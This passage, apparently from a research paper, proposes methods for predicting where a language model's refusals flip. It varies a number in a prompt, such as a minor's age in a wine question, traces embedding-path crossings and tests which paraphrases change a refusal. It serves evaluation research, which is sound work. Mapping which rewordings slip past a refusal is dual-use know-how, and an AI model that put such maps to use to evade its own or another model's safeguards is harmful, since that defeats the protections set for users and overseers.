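Some prompts contain a natural scale. In "I am 16 years old. Which wine goes well with fish?", the age can vary from 10 to 30, and all 21 versions are ordinary text. A model that won't recommend alcohol to minors should start to answer around the legal drinking age. The age at which it starts is easy to interpret and can be compared with the legal one. Arnold and colleagues varied an integer in this way, though not to study refusal.

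Tokenization needs checking here too, because a tokenizer may split some numbers and not others, which can create artificial jumps like the one Arnold and colleagues found between 2020 and 2021. Adding a second scale, such as the number of worked examples in the persona experiments, would turn the line into a grid. With 21 ages and 0 to 10 examples, the grid has 231 real prompts, few enough to test them all. This approach is limited because many behaviors don't depend on a quantity, such as those that change when "kill" is replaced with "stop".

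Text-based controls also work on closed models, whose providers rarely accept embeddings as input. A soft prompt normally works only on the model it was trained on, but a text prompt can be reused on other models. Kongsomjit and colleagues saw no loss of performance when they gave their translated prompts to GPT-4o mini. An embedding map of an open model could therefore suggest prompts to try on a closed one, but someone would first have to turn its crossings into text.

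### Predicting flips among paraphrases

The claim that crossings predict something about real text can be tested directly by checking whether crossings on embedding paths predict which held-out paraphrases will change a model's behavior, and whether they do so better than text similarity does.

An experimenter would start with prompts that the model clearly answers or clearly refuses, and collect several paraphrases of each. ParaGuard, which has groups of five paraphrases, could be a source. From each original prompt, the experimenter would follow paths to several reference prompts that produce the opposite behavior, and record the distance to the nearest crossing. If crossings reflect how the model behaves on real text, prompts with a nearby crossing should have more paraphrases that flip the behavior.

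The paraphrases must not be endpoints of these paths, because a path to a paraphrase ends with the model's response to it, which is the outcome to be predicted. The experimenter should also keep all paraphrases of a prompt in the same set when splitting the data into fitting and test sets.

The comparison needs a strong measure of text similarity, such as shared words or distance between internal states. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) measured distance between internal states at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B and found different patterns for paraphrases that broke a model's answer and paraphrases that preserved it. Part of that analysis used the text of the answers, which would not be available for a forecast, so a fair baseline can use only the distance between the two questions.

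Crossings should also have to predict which paraphrases flip a refusal better than the log-odds of refusal at the original prompt do. A prompt that the model only just refuses is likely to have both a nearby crossing and many paraphrases that the model doesn't refuse. If the log-odds predict the flips equally well, a single run of the model can replace the search for crossings.

Held-out paraphrases are a demanding test because patterns inside a model can depend on exact wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction that separated two sets of activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a signal for correct answers in Qwen2-7B lost only about 7% of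 its performance on paraphrases, but these only added openings such as "The answer is:" to the same answer. The result could therefore depend on the choice of paraphrases, so the test should include changes of vocabulary and sentence structure.

Flips are rare, so the test needs many paraphrases. *SecJev* (2026) tested security models of four sizes on 1,400 pairs of paraphrased questions, and the two answers agreed for 95.4% to 98.4% of pairs. At a flip rate of 3%, collecting 200 flips would take about 6,700 paraphrases. An AUROC near 0.7 would then have a standard error of about 0.02, compared with 0.07 for a study a tenth of that size. Flips need to be counted directly rather than inferred from accuracy, because on one task a SecJev model's accuracy changed by one percentage point even though 23% of its answers changed.

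Random variation between replies can also look like a flip. The experimenter could remove most false flips by drawing 20 replies to each text and counting a flip only if at least 15 replies to one text are refusals and at least 15 to the other are not. A prompt with a true refusal rate of one half produces 15 or more refusals only about 2% of the time. To use fewer replies, the experimenter could draw one reply to every paraphrase first, then repeat only the apparent flips and a random sample of the rest, which would give an estimate of how many flips the first pass missed.

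If the distance to a crossing improves the forecast after controlling for text similarity and log-odds, embedding paths provide information about real language that those measures don't, even though those measures require less compute. If it doesn't, the crossings may still be useful for studying the network, but a developer who wants to know how the model will respond to users' prompts would do better to search the text graph.
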